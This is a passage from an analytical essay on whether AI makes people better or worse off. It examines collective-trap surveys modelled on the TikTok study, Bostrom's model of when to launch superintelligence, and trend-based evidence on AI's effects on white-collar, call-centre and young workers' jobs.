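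The trap looks hard to escape. Even with most other participants gone, the average user would want to be paid $39 to leave TikTok (second row of the table). So if all the students agreed to quit, many would want to return, and a voluntary agreement might not last. Bursztyn and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by using the product whatever the others do, but everybody ends up worse off than if nobody used it.

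The result is much stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. Sixty percent of TikTok users would have paid for the mass switch-off, compared with 46% of Instagram users, and the median Instagram user valued the platform's existence at +$10. The −$6 average for Instagram therefore comes from a minority who strongly dislike it.

The students who agreed to take part were also not typical. Only 57% of the TikTok users who started the survey agreed to join the deactivation study, and those who refused may like the platform more. Among Instagram users, 39% of those who refused said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. No deactivation ever took place, because the researchers had said they would go ahead if they recruited two thirds of the students at a university, and they never recruited that many. Students in the Instagram survey gave this a 45% chance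 on average, and those who thought it more likely were no fonder of the platform.

As a check, Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment on navigation apps such as Google Maps. Users wanted money to give the apps up, whether they alone or everybody would lose them, so the method doesn't automatically produce negative values. But users valued the apps less when everybody would lose them, even though hardly anyone is left out by not using a navigation app. The researchers suggest this may be because some people dislike big technology companies or seeing others stare at their phones. Some of the fall for TikTok could have the same cause, and many people dislike AI companies too.

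### From TikTok to chatbots

The reasoning behind the trap gives a simple correction to the $172 billion surplus from unilateral removal, which is to add the effect that other people's AI use has on someone who goes without, counted once for every person in the population. If that effect is negative, the surplus overstates the benefit of AI. If the total harm exceeds the surplus, AI is harmful compared with a world without it.

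The $172 billion a year works out to about $70 a month for each of the 206 million Americans aged 18 to 64, the age group used in the estimate. If living without AI among people who have it is on average $70 a month worse than living where nobody has it, the whole surplus disappears. The corresponding figure for TikTok in the student sample, users and nonusers together, is about $72 for four weeks. Leaving companies' profits aside, an effect as large as TikTok's would make people worse off on average than they would be in a world without AI. Nobody has measured the figure for AI, and students' feelings about TikTok are a poor guide to it.

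They are a poor guide because people use chatbots and TikTok for different things. TikTok is social, so a student who isn't on it misses what her friends are talking about. In the 2026 survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 84% of users looked for information with AI, and 55% got practical guidance from it. For these purposes a chatbot seems more like a map than like TikTok, because someone who asks it for a recipe does no obvious harm to a neighbour who uses a cookbook.

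Work and school are more worrying because people there compete for jobs, grades and promotions. About 49% of the respondents used AI for their job, and they valued it more than otherwise similar users who didn't. Some of that extra value may come from real improvements in their work, which would benefit customers and employers, but some may come from keeping up with colleagues who also use AI, and the survey can't separate the two. The value of keeping up would vanish if nobody had AI.

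The effect on others could also be positive. If researchers use AI to find a new drug, the patients who take it benefit even if they have never used a chatbot and would need no payment to give up access to one. In that case, unilateral removal understates AI's value.

### Parents and AI at school

Schools are the only area where economists have looked for a trap involving AI. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with parents of children aged 13 to 18. Three of the five authors also worked on the TikTok study. They suspected that parents want their children to keep up with classmates in the short run but worry that AI will affect children's skills in the long run. A parent with both concerns might buy AI for her own child and still wish that no child had it.

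In the two main experiments, 1,992 parents stated the most they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their teenager. Each parent gave four answers, for situations where 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of teenagers in their state used AI. One parent in a hundred would actually receive either the subscription or some money, depending on their answers, under rules that made it best to answer truthfully. In the first experiment, the amount rose by about $1.83 for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of teenagers using AI, so parents would pay over 60% more at 80% than at 20%.

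All the parents in the first experiment read that AI helps students with writing and language tasks while they use it. About half also read a warning, based on a school experiment, that students who had used AI did nearly 20% worse on a quantitative reasoning test once they had to work without it.

The warning led parents to expect, on average, that AI would damage children's cognitive skills, while parents who had not read it still expected an improvement. But the warned parents were willing to pay only 36 cents less, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The warning did increase support for a ban. When asked whether they would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI tools and that students learn as they did before, 57% of the warned parents said yes, compared with 44% of the others.

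This looks like the TikTok pattern. In the study's later version, *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions* (PNAS), Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues make the comparison with a trap fairly directly, writing that competition can spread a technology "even if most adopters would prefer a collective ban". In the first experiment, though, a majority preferred the ban only among parents who had read the warning.

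A bigger problem is that the ban question didn't measure how much parents value a ban. A parent who slightly prefers one counts the same as a parent who would pay hundreds of dollars for it. If a ban were worth $10 to each of the 57% who want it and cost each of the others $20, then for every hundred parents it would bring gains of $570 and losses of $860. Aggregate welfare would fall even though most parents wanted the ban.

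The TikTok study suggests that questions that don't involve money can understate or overstate how many people would want a platform gone. Only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok, but 60% would have paid to switch it off on campus. For Instagram, the figures were 57% and 46%. The questions also differed in scope, since the first was about the whole world and the second was about four weeks at one university. Still, people who preferred a world without a platform were much more likely to be willing to pay to switch it off, so the answers to the first question are somewhat informative.

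Parents' reasons were mixed as well. In the first experiment, 458 of the 993 parents wanted no student to use AI but let their own teenager use it at least occasionally. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked why, about 20% mentioned social pressure, such as a fear that their child would fall behind. This was the most common answer, and the researchers treat the figure as a minimum because people often leave things out of written replies. But 13% said they allowed AI only outside schoolwork, and another 13% allowed only limited or supervised use. Those parents think some uses of AI are fine and others are not, so they aren't in a trap.

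Two follow-up experiments varied how many teenagers used AI and found no clear change in support for a ban. Bursztyn and colleagues use this to rule out another explanation of the main result, that parents take other families' use as a sign that AI is good. Parents who reasoned this way should want a ban less when more teenagers use AI. The finding also counts slightly against the trap, because a ban should become more attractive as more classmates gain an advantage from AI. The evidence is too weak to settle this. One follow-up had only 200 parents, and its margin of error allows for a rise in support of up to 16 percentage points. The other had 674, but its information changed their beliefs about AI use by only about 15 points.

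The finding that warnings leave demand unchanged also has limits. In the second main experiment, which didn't mention the benefits of AI, the warning reduced demand somewhat more. Both experiments recruited parents through Prolific, an online research platform, and kept only the 49.9% who passed a question about how the payment rules worked. These parents probably understood what they were doing, but they may not represent parents in general.

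Even a perfect version of this study would answer a narrower question than whether AI is harmful, because the ban would apply only to students. Employers, universities and everyone else would still have AI. A parent might oppose the ban because her child will need AI at work later, yet still prefer a world where nobody had it. The respondents are also parents, although much of the gain or loss would fall on their children.

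The experiments establish that parents' demand for AI rises when other families use it, which is one element of a trap. They don't measure how much a child without AI loses when other families use it, so they don't show whether that loss exceeds the benefits.

### What a survey about everyone would have to ask

A useful survey would ask the same person how much compensation she would want if only she gave up AI, and how much she would want if everyone did. The second amount could be negative, meaning she would pay for everyone to give it up. Subtracting the first amount from the second gives the effect on her of other people's AI use when she has none.

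The survey would have to say which AI systems would be removed, when, for how long and what would replace them. It would have to include people who never use AI, whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues screened out, because non-users' gains and losses appear nowhere else. It should also tell respondents, as the TikTok study did, that others will be fairly compensated, so that they report only the effects on their own lives. Otherwise, respondents might include their guesses about other people's losses, and adding up the answers could count the same loss twice.

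Real stakes would be hard to arrange because nobody can switch off AI across a country for a survey. But a school or a company might switch it off for a month, which would at least show whether the amounts change sign when everyone in a small group loses access, as they did for TikTok.

No survey of this kind seems to have appeared in 2026. The closest is a YouGov poll of British adults. According to TechRadar's *It's not just you*, 42% would get rid of generative AI entirely if they could, and 22% were undecided. Among people aged 18 to 24, 55% would get rid of it, which fits loosely with the American valuation survey, where younger users wanted less money than older ones to give up AI. The poll asked about removing AI for everyone, and those who would remove it seem to outnumber those who would keep it. But the poll attached no price to the choice, so it has the same weakness as the parents'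 ban question. Removing AI would lower welfare if the 42% gained a little and the rest lost a lot.

Most other polls ask about attitudes toward AI rather than whether it has made people better off. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five American surveys and found more negative than positive views of AI in every one. In a Pew survey, for example, 52% of people were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the answer in between. Because these results are consistent across different wordings, they are good evidence about attitudes. But a person can be worried about where AI is heading and still be better off today than she would be without it.

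People may also object to the speed of AI development more than to AI's existence. In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted AI development to slow down but not to stop. Similarly, in a small additional survey by the TikTok researchers, 91% of iPhone owners said they would prefer a new model every two years instead of every year. Someone who wants slower progress is comparing the present with a world where AI develops more slowly, so a question that offers only AI or no AI would misrepresent her view.

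Even the best survey would be limited by what people know. A user can judge fairly well what a month without a chatbot would be like, but she can't easily judge what wages, schools or medical research would be like in a country that had never had one, or how many lives might depend on the difference. Her answer about collective removal is therefore partly a forecast, and the parents' experiment shows how much a short warning can change it.

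## What if the world without advanced AI is itself deadly?

AI's largest effect might be on how long people live, which a survey about giving up chatbots for a month can't measure. If future AI could stop people from ageing, almost everybody alive today would die much sooner in a world that never built it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that for people alive today, developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could therefore be worth even a high risk of killing everyone. The argument surprised many readers because Bostrom is best known for warning about that risk.

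Bostrom thinks that opponents of superintelligence who compare building it to Russian roulette get the baseline wrong. Someone who refuses to play goes home unharmed, but about 170,000 people already die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. She might die on the operating table, but without the operation she can expect to live only several more months. In response to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book against superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom says one could equally claim that everyone dies if nobody builds it.

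Bostrom's baseline is a world that never launches superintelligence. Such a world could still have today's chatbots and drug-discovery software, so it allows more AI than the no-advanced-AI baseline does. He counts only people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting perspective, and leaves future generations for later work.

### Where the 97% comes from

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that without it, the average person has 40 years left, which is roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of a little over 30. With it, he assumes medicine could keep everybody as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of those 20-year-olds die each year. If that risk never rose with age, people would live for another 1,400 years on average.

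Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97.1%. At exactly that risk, people would have a 2.9% chance of 1,400 more years, which averages out to the 40 years they would have had anyway.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year life expectancy. If superintelligence only raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the break-even risk would be 33%. The result also depends on treating a year of life in the distant future as equal to a year of life now. If each year counts for 3% less than the one before, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 present years and 40 expected years are worth about 18, so the break-even risk is about 44%.

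In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom denied that the model shows a 97% risk is acceptable. He said it shows only that, given the assumptions, launching would raise life expectancy at risks up to that level, and that he included this result because some opponents of AI had claimed or hinted otherwise. The model leaves out who bears the risk and the possibility that people may value each extra year less when they already have many. Bostrom notes in the paper that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, although the flip would leave their life expectancy unchanged.

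### Launching now or launching later

A patient who would benefit from surgery might still do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon. Bostrom's next model therefore allows for delay. While people wait, some of them die of ordinary causes, but safety researchers keep reducing the chance of catastrophe. If the launch happens after t years and the risk has by then fallen to p(t), life expectancy is

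E(t) = 40 × (1 − e^(−t/40)) + 1,400 × e^(−t/40) × (1 − p(t))

The first part of the formula is the time people live before the launch. In the second part, e^(−t/40) is the share of people who survive until the launch, and 1 − p(t) is the chance it goes well.

Suppose that a launch today would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, and that each year of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk. Bostrom finds that the best time to launch is then 9.4 years from now. His formula gives these life expectancies:

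| Choice | Risk at launch | Expected years of life left |
|---|---|---|
| Never launch | none | 40 |
| Launch now | 50% | 700 |
| Launch in 9.4 years, after safety progress | 19% | 910 |
| Launch in 9.4 years, with no safety progress | 50% | 562 |

Launching now is better by 660 years than never launching, but worse by 210 years than waiting for safety to improve. So two people who agree on every number can still disagree about whether launching now is beneficial or harmful, because one compares it with never launching and the other with waiting. Anyone who uses waiting as the baseline also has to specify how the delay is used. The last row shows that launching now would be better than waiting if nobody used the delay to make AI safer.

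With safety progress of 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%, however high it was at the start. At that point, another year of work would cut the risk by about two percentage points, but the deaths during that year would cancel the gain. With progress of 1% a year, the launch point is 69%, because waiting reduces the risk so slowly, and with progress of 50% a year it is about 3%. All three are well below 97%. The 97% figure applies to a choice between launching now and never launching, so it is of little use to anyone who can wait.

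The model probably overstates the harm of waiting. It spreads deaths evenly over time, so that 2.5% of people die in each year of delay. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. Using that death rate in the formula lowers the launch point from 19% to about 6% and lengthens the best delay in the example from 9.4 years to about 20. The best delay would actually be somewhat shorter than 20 years, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age.

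### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom's practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they have AI capable enough to launch, then pause before deploying it widely. The advice comes from a more detailed model in which safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study.

In one of his settings, a launch today would have a 20% chance of catastrophe, and the finished system would normally arrive in five years. Until it arrives, safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk per year. The rate then rises to 70% a year for 3.6 months, drops to 25% a year for the following year, and then slows again. The setting also discounts future years by 3%, assumes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good, and gives each extra year less weight the more of them a person has.

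If nobody can change when the system arrives, the best plan is to pause for 9.4 months after the five years end. The risk at launch is then about 9%. If developers could get the system immediately, the best plan would be to do so and then pause for 1.3 years, launching at a risk of about 10%. People would get the benefits four and a half years sooner, with about one percentage point more risk. The difference in risk is small because the first 3.6 months with the finished system remove 30% of the risk, while five years of earlier work remove only 23%.

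Bostrom assumes this burst of progress rather than measuring it. The advice also depends on the starting risk. If it were 80% in the same setting, the best plan would be to take the full five years and then pause for another 2.2 years. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire, and says that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy, partly because nobody controls the timing. Whether developers could coordinate a delay at all is a question of feasibility.

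### What the model leaves out

The first model adds up expected years of life regardless of who gets them. Bostrom notes that the chance of catastrophe could also stand for the share of people who die. A LessWrong commenter used this reading to construct a second deal, in which 97% of people are killed for certain and the other 3% live for 1,400 years. The average is 42 years, so the deal is acceptable under the model, although most people would find it monstrous. Bostrom replied that there may be reasons to treat killing part of the population differently from allowing technology to advance, even when the totals match, and that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as to unequal chances. Both replies seem reasonable, but they rely on considerations that the first model doesn't include.

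Even if everyone faces the same risk from a launch, some people have more reason to wait than others. In the earlier example, with a 50% risk and 10% progress a year, Bostrom's formula gives a best delay of about four months for someone with 10 years left to live and almost 13 years for someone with 60 years left. Bostrom discusses this conflict at length, and argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and often can't wait.

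Another commenter asked why we should expect everyone to get the longer life. If only 3,000 billionaires got it, the average person's life expectancy would rise by about four and a half hours, and the break-even risk would fall from 97% to about 1 in 80,000. In the model, death is also the worst outcome, but the commenter cousin_it argued that people might end up in permanent servitude to whoever controlled the AI. If failure were as bad as 1,400 years of life are good, the break-even risk would be 49%.

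People might also live much longer without superintelligence. If ordinary medicine, perhaps helped by more limited AI, raised remaining life expectancy to 700 years, the break-even risk would be 50%. Bostrom agrees that such progress would be a reason to wait longer. In the five-year setting above, with the starting risk changed to 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years. It grows to 6.3 years if death rates fall without a launch to the level that a successful launch would bring. When a commenter complained that he never estimates how likely this is, Bostrom answered that longevity research has been slow so far, but still gave no estimate. This is a serious gap because the comparison with surgery assumes that the patient has no other treatment.

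Jan Kulveit objected that people want more than long and pleasant lives. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, for example. Bostrom replied that caring about one's children favours a later launch but caring about one's parents favours an earlier one, and in the paper he suggests the two roughly cancel out. That may be true of relatives who are already alive, but it doesn't cover the wish for humanity to continue, which he set aside for a possible later paper.

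The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, makes the same complaint about his own concern for future generations. He also doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Neither he nor Bostrom has a survey on this, and a dying person might answer differently. Häggström thinks that nobody should launch superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. The surgery comparison supports him, since surgeons need their patients' consent. Bostrom replied to a similar point from Kulveit that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform the decision, whoever makes it.

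Commenters also returned to the difference between harming people and failing to benefit them. One wrote that a pause would gravely harm billions of people by delaying medical progress, and another replied that a delayed cure is only a forgone benefit. The first then compared a pause to holding a gun to a surgeon's head. Klocksiem's test depends on whether someone had to intervene to prevent a better outcome that was close at hand, so banning a nearly finished cure would be a harm. A pause long before the cure exists is harder to classify, though the classification makes no difference to aggregate welfare.

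### Counting people who don't exist yet

The most heated objection was that Bostrom counts only people now alive. The commenter habryka argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments also give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, and spend far more on their current citizens than on preventing climate change. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. That seems right, and it is a problem for using the model to guide policy.

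Häggström calls the paper's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions as just the results of a calculation. Bostrom said on LessWrong that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible view and so worth working out. The paper states the restriction clearly at the start and in its conclusion. But the comparison with surgery depends on that restriction, because a failed launch, unlike a surgeon's mistake, would prevent every later generation from existing.

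Including future people makes the comparison harder, because the two worlds would contain different people. Who is born depends on who meets whom and when they conceive a child. A technology that changes people's jobs, homes and lifespans would change both, so after a few generations hardly anybody in the world with superintelligence would also have existed in the world without it. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous.

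If AI changes who is born, it causes trouble for the counterfactual account of harm, which asks whether a person would have been better off otherwise. Suppose that with AI a billion children are born whose lives are worth 60 each, and that without AI a billion different children would have been born with lives worth 70 each. Aggregate welfare is lower with AI, but none of the children born is worse off than she would have been, because without AI she would never have existed. Over long periods, then, the claim that people fare worse with AI can only mean that the people who live in the world with AI fare worse than the different people who would have lived without it.

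Aggregate welfare can still be compared if the rule for adding lives together covers people who exist in only one of the worlds. Suppose that the rule adds up all the years that anybody lives, that future people would live for 73 years with or without superintelligence, and that humanity would survive without it. If V is the total number of years future people would live, divided by the number of people alive today, the break-even risk becomes 1,360 ÷ (1,400 + V).

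| Future people for each person alive today | Break-even risk (now or never) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 10 | 64% |
| 100 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 2% |

At today's birth rate, it would take about 6,000 years for 100 future people to be born for each person now alive. A launch with a 50% risk, which looked very beneficial earlier, becomes worse than never launching once there are more than about 18 future people for each person now alive.

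Bostrom could object to the assumption that humanity would survive without superintelligence, since he expects it to reduce other threats such as engineered diseases and war. If the future is very large and a successful launch would remove all those threats, launching is better than never launching whenever the launch is less likely than those threats to cause extinction. The comparison with launching later changes even more, because future generations would lose very little from a delay of a few decades and gain a great deal from any reduction in the risk of extinction. Bostrom made this argument in 2003, showing that very long delays could in theory be best if they made extinction less likely.

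Not everyone accepts that possible people should count this way. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that if there could be more than 10²³ future people, the billions alive today would barely count. Another said it is far from obvious that altruism requires creating happy people while others are suffering. But the timing changes even if people care only a little about the future. A third commenter reran Bostrom's model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for all future generations. With a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the launch moves from 8 months to 11 years away. People alive today could still expect to live about 1,000 more years, and the chance of extinction at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%.

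## Is it harmful compared with the trend before deployment?

Nobody can observe what would have happened without AI, so a trend baseline estimates it by projecting forward from the well-recorded years before AI arrived. Most evidence that uses this baseline is about jobs, because governments and payroll companies count them every month.

### How to draw a trend

The simplest method is extrapolation, which means fitting a line or curve to the years before deployment and extending it. If employment in an occupation grew by 2% a year until 2022, the extrapolated level for 2026 is about 8% above the 2022 level. This method assumes that growth would have continued at the same rate without AI. If growth would have slowed anyway, because of a recession or an ageing population, an analyst using this method would wrongly attribute the slowdown to AI.

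Difference in differences uses a comparison group to allow for such events. Researchers pick one group that is exposed to AI and another that is less exposed, and calculate:

effect = change in the exposed group − change in the less exposed group

A recession that affects both groups equally cancels out. The groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes that without AI they would have changed by the same amount, an assumption economists call parallel trends. Researchers usually check whether the groups moved together before AI arrived. If they did, the assumption is more plausible, but it could still be false for the years afterwards. The method also assumes that AI doesn't affect the less exposed group.

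When no single unexposed group is similar enough, researchers can build a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of several unexposed groups. Suppose one region introduces AI in its hospitals and other regions don't. If a mixture of 60% of one unexposed region and 40% of another closely matched the first region's waiting times over the previous ten years, the mixture's later waiting times can serve as the baseline. This assumes that the match would have lasted without AI and that AI hasn't changed the regions in the mixture. The match also has to cover a long period, because with enough regions to choose from, some mixture will fit a few years by luck. Chatbots became available in most countries at about the same time, so unaffected places are hard to find.

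### Before, on trend and without AI

People often confuse three claims: that people are worse off than before AI, that they are worse off than if the trend before AI had continued, and that they are worse off than they would be without AI. In this invented example, two countries start with an average welfare of 100 and then use AI for four years.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Projected trend after four years | 108 | 92 |
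| Without AI after four years | 101 | 98 |
| Actual welfare after four years | 103 | 96 |
| Change from before | +3 | −4 |
| Compared with the trend | −5 | +4 |
| Compared with no AI | +2 | −2 |

Welfare in country A had been rising by two points a year before deployment. A recession that AI didn't cause would have held the total rise to one point, but AI made up for part of the loss. Welfare still ended below the trend, so comparing it with the trend makes AI look harmful when it actually helped. In country B, welfare had been falling by two points a year. A new medicine would have stopped most of the decline, but AI undid part of the improvement. Because welfare still ended above the trend, the same comparison makes AI look beneficial there, although it did harm.

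The comparison with the past correctly suggests that AI helped people in A, but only by luck. In a deeper recession, they could have ended up worse off than before even though AI had helped them, like Immerman's patient with the worsening disease.

A comparison group can fix the error in A's trend. Suppose a neighbouring country has no AI but had the same earlier growth and the same recession, and its welfare rises from 100 to 101. Difference in differences then gives 3 − 1 = 2, the correct effect. But if companies in A use AI to take customers from the neighbour, and the neighbour's welfare falls to 98 instead, the method gives 3 − (−2) = 5, and the harm to the neighbour counts as a benefit to A.

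### Missing white-collar jobs

*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report, uses extrapolation. The report comes from the Burning Glass Institute, an American labour research group, and RAISE US, which former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs. If the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued, it would have about 33.4 million, so 1.5 million jobs are "missing". White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

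The 700,000 figure is a comparison with the past and the 1.5 million figure with a trend, and neither is an estimate of AI's effect. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

The estimated number of missing jobs depends heavily on which years are used to set the trend. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, had earlier found twice as many. He fitted a trend to the years 2015 to 2019, when employment in finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services grew by 1.9% a year, and extended it from December 2019. By early 2026, employment was about 3 million, or 8%, below that trend.

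The two counts seem to cover different sets of jobs, since Levanon's figures imply about 34.5 million actual jobs. But the growth rate alone could account for a difference this large. His figures imply a starting level of about 33.4 million. From there, projected growth of 1.2% a year instead of 1.9% would reduce the shortfall to 1.5 million, and growth of 0.5% would eliminate it. A period that starts in 2005 includes the deep recession of 2008 and 2009, which probably makes its trend flatter. A period of only good years can make the trend too steep. American unemployment fell for most of the 2010s, and employers can't keep hiring at that pace once most people who want work have it.

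Levanon argues that the gap is hard to blame on the pandemic, because employment had essentially returned to the trend by late 2022 and only then drifted away. He adds that the information sector, which includes much of the technology industry, accounts for less than a tenth of the gap, so excessive hiring by technology companies can't be the main explanation. These are good reasons to doubt that the pandemic explains the whole gap. But employment may have reached the trend in 2022 only because of a temporary boom. If so, its underlying growth had already slowed.

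His other argument is weaker. He says that if nothing lasting had changed, the gap should narrow as conditions settle, yet it keeps widening. But any lasting slowdown would keep widening the gap, including one caused by slower population growth. The timing also counts against AI as the original cause. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) dates the peak of employment in these sectors to November 2022. ChatGPT came out on the last day of that month, whereas the Federal Reserve had started raising interest rates in March 2022. AI could still explain why employment did not recover later.

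The Burning Glass report also finds that in industries that use a lot of AI, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average for 2021 to 2026, while the share in the wider economy barely changed. That average includes the pandemic boom and more than three years of chatbot use, so it isn't a baseline from before deployment.

### Call centres

Call centres are a more direct test, because answering customers' questions is one of the jobs that chatbots do best. In October 2026, the workforce data company Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that worldwide headcount was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of Revelio's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight were lower than a year earlier.

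The 5.3% fall is measured against past headcount, and it probably understates the shortfall from the trend, since the industry had been growing for more than a decade. However, measuring from the peak makes the fall look larger than measuring from any other date would. Headcount kept rising for a year after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so a comparison starting then would show a smaller fall, or none.

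Revelio's better evidence compares occupations. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment moved in line with employment in other office and administrative work before ChatGPT. Afterwards, it stalled or shrank while employment in the other work kept growing. High interest rates or the end of the pandemic could explain this only if they hit call centres harder than other offices. The end of the pandemic might have done so if people had made more calls while shopping and banking from home, and companies later needed fewer staff.

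The comparison group is also exposed to AI. If chatbots slowed hiring in other offices too, the gap understates their total effect. If former call-centre workers moved into jobs in the comparison group, each move lowered employment in one group and raised it in the other, so the gap counts the move twice. Half of those who move end up in other customer service, sales or office work, but the comparison group is probably large enough to keep the double counting small.

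Other reports disagree about whether the industry is growing. Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* describes overseas call-centre employment as still rising fast, and quotes the economist Torsten Slok's view that AI is helping the industry to expand. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that outsourcing in the Philippines, which employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, is still growing. Part of the disagreement may come from definitions, since the Philippine figure includes information technology and other business services. Jobs could also move from rich countries to poorer ones while the world total falls. A growing industry can still be below its trend, so growth in the Philippines doesn't rule out job losses from AI there.

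### Young workers

Recent American graduates had an unemployment rate of 5.6% in early 2026, according to SIEPR, an economics institute at Stanford. That was 1.6 percentage points higher than three years earlier. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) is the best-known attempt to find out whether AI is responsible. Its latest version uses payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month up to June 2026. The paper ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help to automate and divides them into five groups.

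Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Growth in the less exposed groups accounts for nearly half of this gap.

Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. Companies mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, with no similar pattern where they use it to assist their own work. This difference is some of the best evidence that AI is involved, because high interest rates would not obviously produce it. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their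 results as early indicators rather than estimates of what AI caused.

The starting date has an unusually large effect on the result. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed. That advantage peaked in mid-2020 and had disappeared by November 2022. Since then, the most exposed occupations have lost another 17 or 18 points. The relative fall is therefore 30 points if measured from mid-2020, but 17 or 18 if measured from 2018–19 or November 2022.

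A critic could extend the earlier decline. The exposed occupations lost 13 points between mid-2020 and November 2022, or almost half a point a month. At that rate, they would have lost another 19 points by June 2026, slightly more than they did. On this baseline, AI has done no harm. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reasonably answer that a decline caused by the end of a pandemic boom should stop once the boom's gains are gone, yet this one continued for more than three years after November 2022. Still, the decline began before chatbots were widely used, so something else must have started it.

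The researchers also checked whether other differences between occupations could explain the gap. The table gives the change in young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth.

| What the estimate adjusts for | Relative change, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Working from home | −15 points |
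| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points |

Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the estimate, partly because the occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. But the measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and may fit office work poorly. Adjusting for education halves the estimate, and with all three adjustments the result is no longer clearly different from zero. It's hard to know which estimate to prefer. The smaller one is better if the pandemic damaged students' education or the market for graduates weakened for other reasons unrelated to AI. But AI may affect graduates because it can do what they learned in college, and adjusting for education would then remove part of the effect the researchers are looking for.

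In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen report that when they adjust for changes that affect a whole firm, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024. They conclude that other factors probably caused at least part of the earlier decline.

The payroll sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the most exposed young workers fell about 2 points behind the least exposed from 2022 to 2024, with a margin of error from a 5.5-point fall to a 1-point rise. The payroll data show a 13-point gap over the same period. Both sources show a gap of more than 20 points in professional, information and financial services. They disagree most on education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explain some of the difference. The evidence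 therefore seems strong for a sharp decline among young people in some offices, but not for a 19% decline nationwide.

The main contrary evidence comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations to government records up to December 2024. Most employers in these occupations had introduced chatbots and workers reported being more productive, but the researchers found no effect on earnings or hours using difference in differences. Another version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, reports that the data rule out effects larger than 2% two years on, and that the result holds for early-career jobs.

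The Danish records stop before the American gap most recently widened, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the payroll gap was already large in 2024. The choice of comparison group may matter more. Comparing people or workplaces that adopted chatbots with those that didn't will miss any effect the two groups share. If companies need fewer copywriters because each one writes faster, copywriters who never use a chatbot may lose work too, and the comparison would show no difference. A survey of workers also leaves out young people whom nobody hired, though a study of workplaces could detect that fewer people were joining.

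### From jobs to welfare

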